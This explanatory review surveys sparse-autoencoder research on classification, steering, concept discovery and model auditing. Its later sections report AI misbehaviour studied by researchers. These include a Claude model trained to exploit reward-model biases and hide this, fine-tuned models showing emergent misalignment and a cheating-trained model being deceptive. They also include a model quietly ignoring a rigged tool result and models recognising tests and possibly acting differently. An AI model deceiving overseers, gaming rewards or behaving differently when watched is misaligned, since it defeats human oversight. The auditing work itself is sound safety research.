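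### Why latents might make better classifiers

A classifier that sees only latents starts with less information than one that sees the whole activation vector. Let $\varepsilon$ be the part of the activation vector $x$ that the autoencoder misses, and let $d_i$ be the direction that latent $i$ writes. For any probe direction $w$,

$$w\cdot x=\sum_i (w\cdot d_i)\,z_i+w\cdot b_{\text{pre}}+w\cdot\varepsilon$$

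If a classifier gives each SAE latent the weight $w\cdot d_i$, where $w$ is the ordinary probe's weight vector and $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, it computes the same score as the ordinary probe, apart from a constant and any signal in the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$. A sparse probe can use only a few latents, so it also loses most of the terms in the sum over latents.

Researchers hoped that restricting a probe to choosing among sparse autoencoder latents would help when training examples are few or messy. An ordinary probe has thousands of free weights, so it can learn accidental patterns in such data. If one latent already represents the concept, the restricted probe has fewer ways to fit those patterns.

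### 113 classification tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested classification with sparse autoencoders on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to telling human text from ChatGPT's. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and its Gemma Scope dictionaries. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the top 16 or 128 latents (sparse probing) and compared it with five standard classifiers trained on the activation vectors, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

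To keep the comparison fair, they imagined a practitioner who has a set of methods, picks whichever does best on validation data, and applies it to the test data. Latents are useful if adding them to the set improves the test score. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score was slightly lower than without them.

Latents were supposed to help most in harder conditions, so the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding latents gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting, although the practitioner chose them for as many as 40 tasks. The researchers also mislabeled up to half the training examples and compared a single latent-based probe directly with logistic regression, but the probe did no better on average.

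Latents also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. An ordinary probe doesn't rely on a ready-made unit like this latent.

The study also shows how a weak baseline can make latents look useful. Most of its probes used only the last token of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the latent-based probe use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, but kept the baselines on the last token, the share of tasks on which it beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. With a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%.

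Similarly, in a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a latent for ungrammatical text often contradicted the labels. A majority vote of three language models also contradicted about 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, the latent matched the vote much more often than a logistic regression trained on the original labels did. Over all sentences, though, the latent and the logistic regression were about equally accurate. The logistic regression could also have revealed the bad labels, since most of the sentences it classified as ungrammatical against their label were in fact ungrammatical.

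The researchers also compared eight autoencoder designs, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka. Newer designs seemed slightly better for probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Harmful requests and Google DeepMind's change of priorities

*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, March 2025) tested how well latents can be used to detect users who want something harmful, even when they disguise the request with a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safety training. The team trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as putting the text in capital letters.

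An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent was much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar ones, by a fairly small margin. The team had expected the opposite from good latents. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

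An ordinary probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse on the unfamiliar prompts. This probe could use every direction in the reconstruction, so sparsity can't be the whole explanation. The autoencoder had discarded some of the signal, which is the $w\cdot\varepsilon$ term in the formula.

The comparison slightly favoured the ordinary probe in one respect, because the team had used latents to clean the data. One of the best latents had turned out to detect question marks, which appeared only in the harmless prompts. Without this cleaning, the ordinary probe might have relied on question marks too.

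Smith and colleagues say that this result alone would not have changed their priorities. They also cite other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge, and faults in sparse autoencoders such as absorption. The few clear successes were mostly in niche settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns). If the method were a big step forward, they argue, "it should not be so hard to find compelling scenarios" where it beats baselines. They concluded that the field had probably invested too much in sparse autoencoders and turned to other work, including comparisons between versions of a model, but they expected latents to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

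In a later discussion with Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, a member of the team said that sparse autoencoders, like clustering, help make partial sense of activation vectors but are unlikely to reveal the directions a model really uses. In December 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued for judging research by progress on concrete problems rather than aiming to reverse-engineer whole models. Google DeepMind gave dictionaries lower priority but did not abandon them, and it released Gemma Scope 2 the same year.

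### A classifier that went into use

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports a case where latents did help. The Japanese company Rakuten wanted to detect names, addresses and other personal details in messages to its AI agents. To protect its users, it needed a classifier that was trained only on invented messages but still worked on real ones.

Probes on latents from Llama 3.1 8B missed fewer personal details in the real messages than probes on the model's activation vectors, including those that learned which tokens to attend to. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, the latent-based probe scored 96%, while the same model prompted to do the task scored 51%. Rakuten deployed the latent-based probes.

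However, a fine-tuned model much smaller than Llama matched them at finding the exact boundaries of each detail and did better when partial matches counted. The result therefore supports latents over other probes on this task, but not over a small fine-tuned model. Goodfire suggests several reasons its results differ from earlier ones, including a larger difference between training and test data, a smaller dictionary and the many messages in Japanese. On English data alone, latents had no advantage. Goodfire was also reporting on its own work for a client.

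### AxBench and its three ratings

The usual comparison for steering is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). Its concepts come from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept has at least one latent whose description matches it. There are 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For the methods that need training, *AxBench* provides 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

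To test steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions while pushing it towards a concept. A language model then rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept ($C$), how well it followed the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F}$$

A response scores 0 if any of its ratings is 0, so a fluent essay about baseball scores 0 if the instruction asked for a soup recipe. The researchers chose the steering strength separately for each concept using five instructions, then tested it on five others.

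The table shows averages over the four layers and each method's AUC for detecting the concept in a text. LoRA and LoReFT are two kinds of small fine-tune, and ReFT-r1 is the researchers' own method, which trains one direction for both detection and steering.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
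| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The lowest steering score a response can get above zero is 1, when all three ratings are 1. The latents' average of 0.165 therefore means that at least five out of six responses scored zero. Difference of means did better, but at least three quarters of its responses must also have scored zero.

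Choosing latents with labelled examples instead of descriptions raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad descriptions explain much of the poor detection. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions focus too much on individual tokens. But counting words detected the concepts about as well as the better-chosen latents did. Choosing latents with labelled examples also did not improve steering.

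Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. This fits the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", in which the best direction for reading a feature differs from the direction that writes it. A latent has a separate direction for each, but both did badly here. The results also qualify an early argument for dictionaries. In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, latents could steer the model, while directions made from a handful of examples mostly failed. Here, a difference of means made from 144 examples did slightly better than latents.

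### Better latents or easier concepts?

One reply to AxBench is that researchers steered with the wrong latents. A latent's description is usually based on what activates it, which may have little to do with its effect on the output. Arad and colleagues therefore proposed selecting latents by an output score, which measures how they change the model's next-token predictions.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) combined this score with a new way of labelling latents. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that fired often on posts with a given tag and rarely on others. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a low output score, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. For each pair, they tried 20 steering strengths, using some instructions to choose one and others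 to test it.

On Gemma 2 9B, latents from several forums steered about as well as LoRA, but prompting was still better. In AxBench, LoRA had scored about 0.6 on this model, and latents had scored 0.14–0.19. On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers could not get latents to steer well.

Tuning the steering strength for each latent probably explains little of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen say AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random latents with the latents' old descriptions and got scores similar to AxBench's.

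The selection of latents matters more. The latents that the new procedure picked steered better than random ones even with their old descriptions and without the output score, which added only a modest gain. But each dictionary had about 131,000 latents, so 50 pairs use fewer than one latent in 2,600. The researchers don't report how the score falls as they keep more pairs, so we don't know how much of the gain would remain with a less selective cutoff.

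AxBench starts with a list of concepts and measures how well each method handles all of them, whereas the new procedure keeps only concepts for which it has found a well-matched latent. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find that it isn't among them. A fair comparison would fix the list of concepts beforehand and count a missing latent as a failure.

The new labels were probably easier too, since prompting scored higher with them than in AxBench. Yet Jørgensen and Hansen compared their latents with LoRA's score on the old concepts. If LoRA also did better with the new labels, the latents might still be well behind it. The researchers reply that easier labels can't fully explain the result, because the latents nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept. That is good evidence that many of the chosen latents do what their new labels say,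 even if they disturb the rest of the response.

Their examples show why the other ratings fall. When they turned up a latent for China and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. The response got full marks for the concept but a total score of zero. With a latent for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" as "bonsoir" but added a warning about drinking, and scored 1.5. The judge could also be too strict. For the Spain concept, it gave no credit to a code comment written in Spanish. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" and recommend it more for checking labels than for use in products.

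### Readability and steering

If latents are the right units for both understanding and control, dictionaries with more readable latents should also steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 autoencoders across three language models, five designs and six levels of L0, from about 50 to 820. They measured each dictionary's readability with SAEBench's automated interpretability score and tested steering on a sample of its latents under AxBench's rules.

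The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.298, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. If we pick two of the autoencoders at random, the one with more readable latents also steers better about 65% of the time. The link was strongest for the sparsest dictionaries, at 0.54, and was not clear at the highest values of L0.

Part of the weakness may come from single-token latents, which score well on readability but may have no useful effect on a whole response.

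Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its likeliest next tokens. On average, these latents steered 53% better than those chosen using Arad and colleagues' output score. Among the latents selected this way, the link between readability and steering disappeared. People who want to steer should therefore choose latents by their effects, but this loses some of the appeal of a dictionary, which was that people could use its descriptions to choose which latents to amplify.

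Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, goes further and builds a steering vector from many latents without needing to interpret any of them. The method records how often each latent fires on a target collection of texts and on a starting collection. For a latent that fires with frequencies $p$ and $q$ in the two collections, it measures the difference as

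$$H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)-\tfrac12H(p)-\tfrac12H(q)$$

where $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the uncertainty about whether the latent fires. The result is zero if the frequencies are equal, and grows as it becomes easier to tell from the latent which collection a text came from. The method then looks for a combination of latents that should bring the firing frequencies closer to the target's while keeping the text natural.

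Morise's test used steering to control which of seven kinds of question the model wrote about a topic, such as questions about causes or alternatives. On Gemma 2 9B, steering with 100 latents produced the intended kind more often than prompting did for five of the seven.

This shows that steering with latents can beat prompting on some tasks, but the comparison is narrower than AxBench's. Morise reports the best result over many strengths for each kind of question, so steering had more chances than the fixed prompt. The main rival steering method also used latents. There were more than 10,000 example texts for each kind of question, so a difference of means or a small fine-tune would have been easy to make. Comparing against either would better show whether the dictionary helped.

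### Does losing mean the latents aren't real?

These results are direct evidence against using sparse autoencoders for known concepts. Labelled examples are cheap when a language model can write them (144 cost less than a cent in AxBench). For most tasks involving known concepts, a prompt, a probe or a small fine-tune works at least as well without training a dictionary. Some researchers have also used neurons for steering, which doesn't require a dictionary either.

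Marks points to a possible exception, in which people know the concept but can't get data that isolates it. For example, they may want to separate a model's representation of the correct answer from its representation of what the user thinks is correct. A probe can't learn the difference if the two always agree in the training data, but a person might be able to tell the latents apart by their descriptions. Marks concedes that the main demonstration of this idea, removing gender bias from a profession classifier, was easier than it seemed, because deleting gendered words also worked well.

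If a sparse autoencoder loses to a simpler method, we need further assumptions to conclude that its latents aren't real. One is that the concept people want is a feature of the model, or a combination of a few. Suppose instead that the model has 200 independent features that each give equally weak evidence of harmful intent, with normally distributed strengths. If a probe that reads all 200 has an AUC of 0.998, a probe limited to 20 of them has an AUC of only about 0.81, even with a perfect dictionary.

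The model might also have its own concept that differs slightly from the human one. One commenter on the DeepMind results imagined a latent for "schmarmful" intent, which nearly always matches the labels for harmful intent but differs from them on unusual prompts. A probe trained on human labels would then detect harmful intent better than the latent, even though the latent would more accurately reflect the model's own concept.

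Another assumption is that the dictionary contains the right latent and that the researchers found it. AxBench shows that finding it matters, since detection improved greatly when latents were chosen using labeled examples rather than descriptions. Even a dictionary made up entirely of real features could lack the one a task needs.

The argument also holds only if a classifier using a few real features copes better with unfamiliar data. Marks doubts this and thinks sparse probes might not generalise much better even if an autoencoder decomposed the activation vectors perfectly. The DeepMind team now shares some of this doubt, but one member still thinks the size of the gap suggests that the autoencoders failed to find the right concepts. Probes also perform worse on the reconstruction, which is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on choosing latents or on using few of them. This shows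 that the dictionary is incomplete, but not that the latents it contains are wrong.

Steering relies on the assumption that turning up a real feature makes the model write about it. But a feature might instead help the model process its input and have little direct effect on what it writes. Pushing a feature far beyond its normal range might also disrupt later layers, whether or not the direction is real.

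Even if sparse autoencoders had beaten the simpler methods, that also would not have settled whether dictionary learning is the right way to read superposition, because autoencoders with random decoder directions did well at sparse probing and Hewitt's steering vectors revealed little about what a direction means.

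## Finding unknown concepts and auditing models

The steering and classification tests all used concepts chosen beforehand. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this explains why sparse autoencoders did badly. They think the method may be poor for acting on known concepts but powerful for discovering unknown ones. Three of the five authors also developed the atomic theory of features.

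Here, "unknown" means that a researcher can't say beforehand which concept answers the question, though the concept itself may be familiar. For example, a researcher knows what surprise is but may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks. A probe is little help because someone has to choose its labels first. A dictionary offers thousands of candidate concepts, and the researcher can pick out those that correlate with clicks.

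The candidates can also be specific. A latent for "rabbit" was active in Claude 3.5 Haiku before the model wrote a line of verse ending in that word. Peng and colleagues point out that if the latent had fired on all animals, it would have been hard to tell whether the model was planning the rhyme.

Their other main example is *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, by Movva, Peng and colleagues. The method trains an autoencoder on text embeddings, selects the latents that best predict an outcome such as clicks, and has a language model describe each one. On artificial data with known answers, it beat the baselines by at least 0.06 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. On real data, it produced more statistically significant hypotheses than language-model prompting, topic models or word-sequence counts, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

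The distinction fits the published results, but doing poorly on known concepts isn't evidence that dictionaries do well on unknown ones. To show that, they have to outperform other discovery methods in direct comparisons, as they did in this one. Other methods can also produce a list of candidates without labels. Arora's team, for example, found the steps from Dallas to Austin by looking through neurons.

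### From latents to a tested hypothesis

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) show how discovery works in practice. Among other things, they examine how Grok-4's answers differ from those of nine other leading models.

1. They collected each model's responses to the same 1,000 chat prompts.
2. They ran the responses through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which of its roughly 61,500 labelled latents fired on each response.
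3. For each latent, they took the share of Grok-4's responses on which it fired and subtracted the highest share for any other model.
4. They wrote new descriptions for the 200 latents with the largest differences, and a language model condensed these into at most ten hypotheses.
5. A judge model read every response and decided whether it had each property, without using the latents.

According to the judge, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than the other models and invited further interaction 46 points more often. In the baseline method, a language model compared responses directly and summarised the differences. The hypotheses from latents held up better in comparisons of many models, and the baseline cost two to eight times as much as using latents.

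The judge checked the same responses that had suggested the hypotheses. With 1,000 responses per model, a gap of 20 points is much too large to be luck, but chance is a bigger problem when researchers search for pairs of latents that occur together. Jiang and colleagues measure this with

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of texts on which latent $i$ fires and $p(i,j)$ the share on which both fire. The score is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they always occur together. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the researchers keep only those with dissimilar descriptions.

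Suppose 5,000 latents each fire on two random texts out of 1,000. They form about 12.5 million pairs, and about 25 of these will have a perfect score by chance. A high-scoring pair is therefore only a hypothesis to test on new data.

Researchers did test one lead this way. In 10,000 training examples for the open model Tulu-3, latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts co-occurred with latents for "hope" in the responses. The researchers read the examples and found that many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". They listed five properties of the prompts that might trigger the phrase, then gave Tulu-3 new prompts that varied these properties.

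The model had learned to use the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and it did so even on some coding problems. Meta's chat version of the same base model never used it.

The language-model baseline had missed this correlation. But Tulu-3's developers already knew about the phrase, because they had included it in formatting instructions for the model that generated the data. Counting unusual phrases in the responses would probably have found the phrase too, though not the kinds of prompt that trigger it.

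### What discovery asks of a dictionary

The conclusion about Tulu-3 doesn't depend on whether the latents are real units of any model. The latents came from a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, and the final test used only prompts and responses. Peng and colleagues argue more generally that once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and ignore the latent's activations.

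A discovery tool therefore needs units that lead to hypotheses that survive independent tests, and enough of these units to justify the effort of testing. The units don't have to be unique. If another random seed had split the mathematics latent in two, either half might have led to the same phrase. They also don't have to be reliable detectors. Absorption makes a latent unsuitable as an alarm for deception, but a latent that misses half the cases can still lead someone to the half it detects.

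The dictionary need not be complete either, as long as the aim is to find something. However, independent tests catch only false leads and don't reveal concepts for which the dictionary has no latent. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that absorption and the choice of training data limit what their method can suggest. An incomplete dictionary is a more serious problem in a safety audit, where people would like to conclude that a model has no hidden faults.

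### A blind audit with four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how well auditors could investigate a model with a hidden objective. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models, which imitate human ratings and supply the scores used to train chatbots. According to these documents, reward models wrongly favour 52 kinds of behaviour, such as putting chocolate in recipes.

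The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. Haiku also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the invented biases.

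| Team | Access | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data and dictionaries | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model, training data and dictionaries | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model and training data, no dictionaries | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Failed after 14+ | 70+ |

Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active latents. After almost 200, the researcher found one that fired most strongly on the invented documents. Those documents made up only one in 10,000 sequences in the pretraining data that the teams received.

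The comparison of times overstates the dictionaries' advantage. Anthropic had planned only one team with access to them, but one member solved the problem before most of the others, who were in California, had woken up, so the organisers made that person a separate team. Team 3 had no dictionaries and was faster than team 2. It started the model's replies with phrases that prompted the model to reveal its reasoning, and noticed mentions of reward models. The team was about to search the training data for that term when another search turned up the documents.

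Marks and colleagues later found that team 1 could have used semantic search, which ranks documents by how closely their embeddings match a query. When they used the same sentence as the query, one of the invented documents ranked 20th. Semantic search never uses the audited model, so it can't have found the document by reading the model's hidden knowledge. The latent, too, may have responded only to a sentence about AI behaviour rather than to the model's hidden knowledge.

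Latents did better than semantic search when the researchers started from examples of the behaviour. Semantic search usually failed with these queries, because a recipe with needless chocolate doesn't resemble an article about reward models, but latents for reward-model bias could still fire on them. Two of these latents were also active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn in ordinary chats. Only 83 latents were active that often, so an auditor could have read through all of them.

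Jiang and colleagues found a similar difference between the two methods. When they searched for a model stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while latents returned a text that repeated itself. This is an advantage over the simplest baseline. But Marks and colleagues already knew the secret when they ran these later tests, and they want more blind audits before drawing a firm conclusion.

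### Latents behind emergent misalignment

A model fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, a problem researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a dictionary to look for the cause in GPT-4o.

They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and ranked 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation rose. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most increased malicious answers. The strongest latent fired on speech by morally dubious characters in ordinary text, and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Many of the other nine related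 to sarcasm or satire.

From this, the team proposed that the model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it. These characters also behave badly in other ways, so the misalignment spreads.

This "toxic persona" latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This result is weaker evidence than a test on new models would be, because the team had used nine of the same misaligned models to rank the latents.

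A better test used models trained on mixtures of good and bad data. The latent's activation rose clearly when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive.

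*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on four open models and again found latents for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and deception. Steering with single latents made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and almost restored normal behavior in misaligned models.

Simpler methods could have found much of this. When OpenAI's team used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers, the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, so anyone who read it could have got the idea of a persona. Finding a direction that controls the behaviour doesn't require a dictionary either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that in 2025 Soligo and colleagues found nearly the same direction in separately trained misaligned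 models. The paper itself extracts its persona directions before any misaligned model exists, and compares them with random directions as a control.

The dictionary made interpretation easier, because each latent comes with the texts that activate it, whereas a direction found by subtracting averages comes without a description. Wang and colleagues say that they also made faster progress with the dictionary than with simpler methods, but they didn't measure this. They call their case relatively easy, because they already knew about the misbehaviour and had questions that reliably produced it. In a partial test of the harder case, they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100.

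### Turning activation vectors into text

The main rival to dictionaries for this job also comes from Anthropic. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list of latents with a passage of text. Their method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector $h$ in place of a word and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this explanation and tries to produce the original vector. Training minimises

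$$\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))\rVert_2^2$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that allow a better reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require readable text, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, which gives an explained variance of 30–40%. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 60–80%. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowers explained variance only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

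### Audits before release

Anthropic used the new method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the other language long before the model switched to it, as if the user were a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. An independent test supported the hypothesis, though a search for training examples with mismatched languages might have found the same fault.

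This audit used dictionary latents differently, to check an explanation. Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output. In one test, the correct answer to a sum was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The natural-language explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. In an attribution graph built from latents, a latent for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92", which supported this explanation. A simpler check would be to give the model sums it can't do without the tool and see whether it reports the tool's answer.

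Auditors also want to know whether a model represents its situation as a test, since it may behave differently in real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, where the model never mentioned being tested. It reports such signs in less than 1% of real conversations on Claude's website.

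These percentages are easy to misread because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations at 50 random tokens per transcript and counted the whole transcript if any one of them mentioned a test. If the explanations were independent, a figure of 26% would require only about 0.6% of them to mention a test. The researchers recommend using the figures only for comparisons. In their comparisons, more realistic prompts generally lowered the figure or left it unchanged, as expected.

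However, testing is a known concept, so simpler tools can look for it. The auditors used the difference between activation vectors for two prompts, one of which said the model was being tested, to make the model represent its situation more or less strongly as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a linear probe or a follow-up question might also detect this.

### The hidden objective again

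To compare the natural-language autoencoder directly with dictionaries, they returned to the model with the hidden objective of pleasing reward models. This time an AI agent did the audit, and they trained both the dictionary and the natural-language autoencoder on general data without the invented documents. With the natural-language autoencoder and no access to the audited model's training data, the agent found the hidden objective in 12–15% of attempts. Without the natural-language autoencoder, it succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability tools.

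Dictionaries did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. Earlier agents had succeeded with a dictionary only when its training data included the invented documents. Team 1's success therefore depended on a dictionary whose training data contained the answer, and an auditor can't count on that if the relevant data are rare or missing.

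The natural-language autoencoder had its own advantage, because both of its halves began as copies of the audited model and so already contained that model's information about the invented biases. It may work partly by drawing out this information, which plain prompts can also do. In the 2025 study, when researchers had the model continue a text *about* the assistant instead of speaking as the assistant, 11.4% of the continuations revealed crucial information about the biases. This rate is per continuation, not per audit, so it can't be compared directly with the agent's success rate.

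The agent also did well when its only tool was search over the pretraining data, and adding the new method did not improve its results. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation.

Even the best result without access to the training data is too weak to rule out a hidden objective. Suppose one model in five has a hidden objective, and an audit detects it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability of a hidden objective falls only from 20% to 17.5%.

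### Plausible but false explanations

A natural-language autoencoder's output can also contain fabricated claims. For a text about Korean historical records, the output included a specific source that the text didn't mention. Such errors were common, and further training didn't make them rarer. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

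Researchers can catch an invented quotation by checking the original text, but they can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation vector doesn't contain. A latent's activation is a simple function of the vector, which leaves much less room for invention, although the latent's description may still be wrong.

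Dictionaries also take less compute than generated explanations. Explaining every token in a 10,000-token transcript, at 500 tokens per explanation, would mean generating five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts and for monitoring a model throughout training, whereas sparse autoencoders and probes might need little enough compute. They also compared the explanations with active latents and generally found strong agreement, but the latents were often too broad to confirm the explanations' specific claims, which are the ones most likely to be false.
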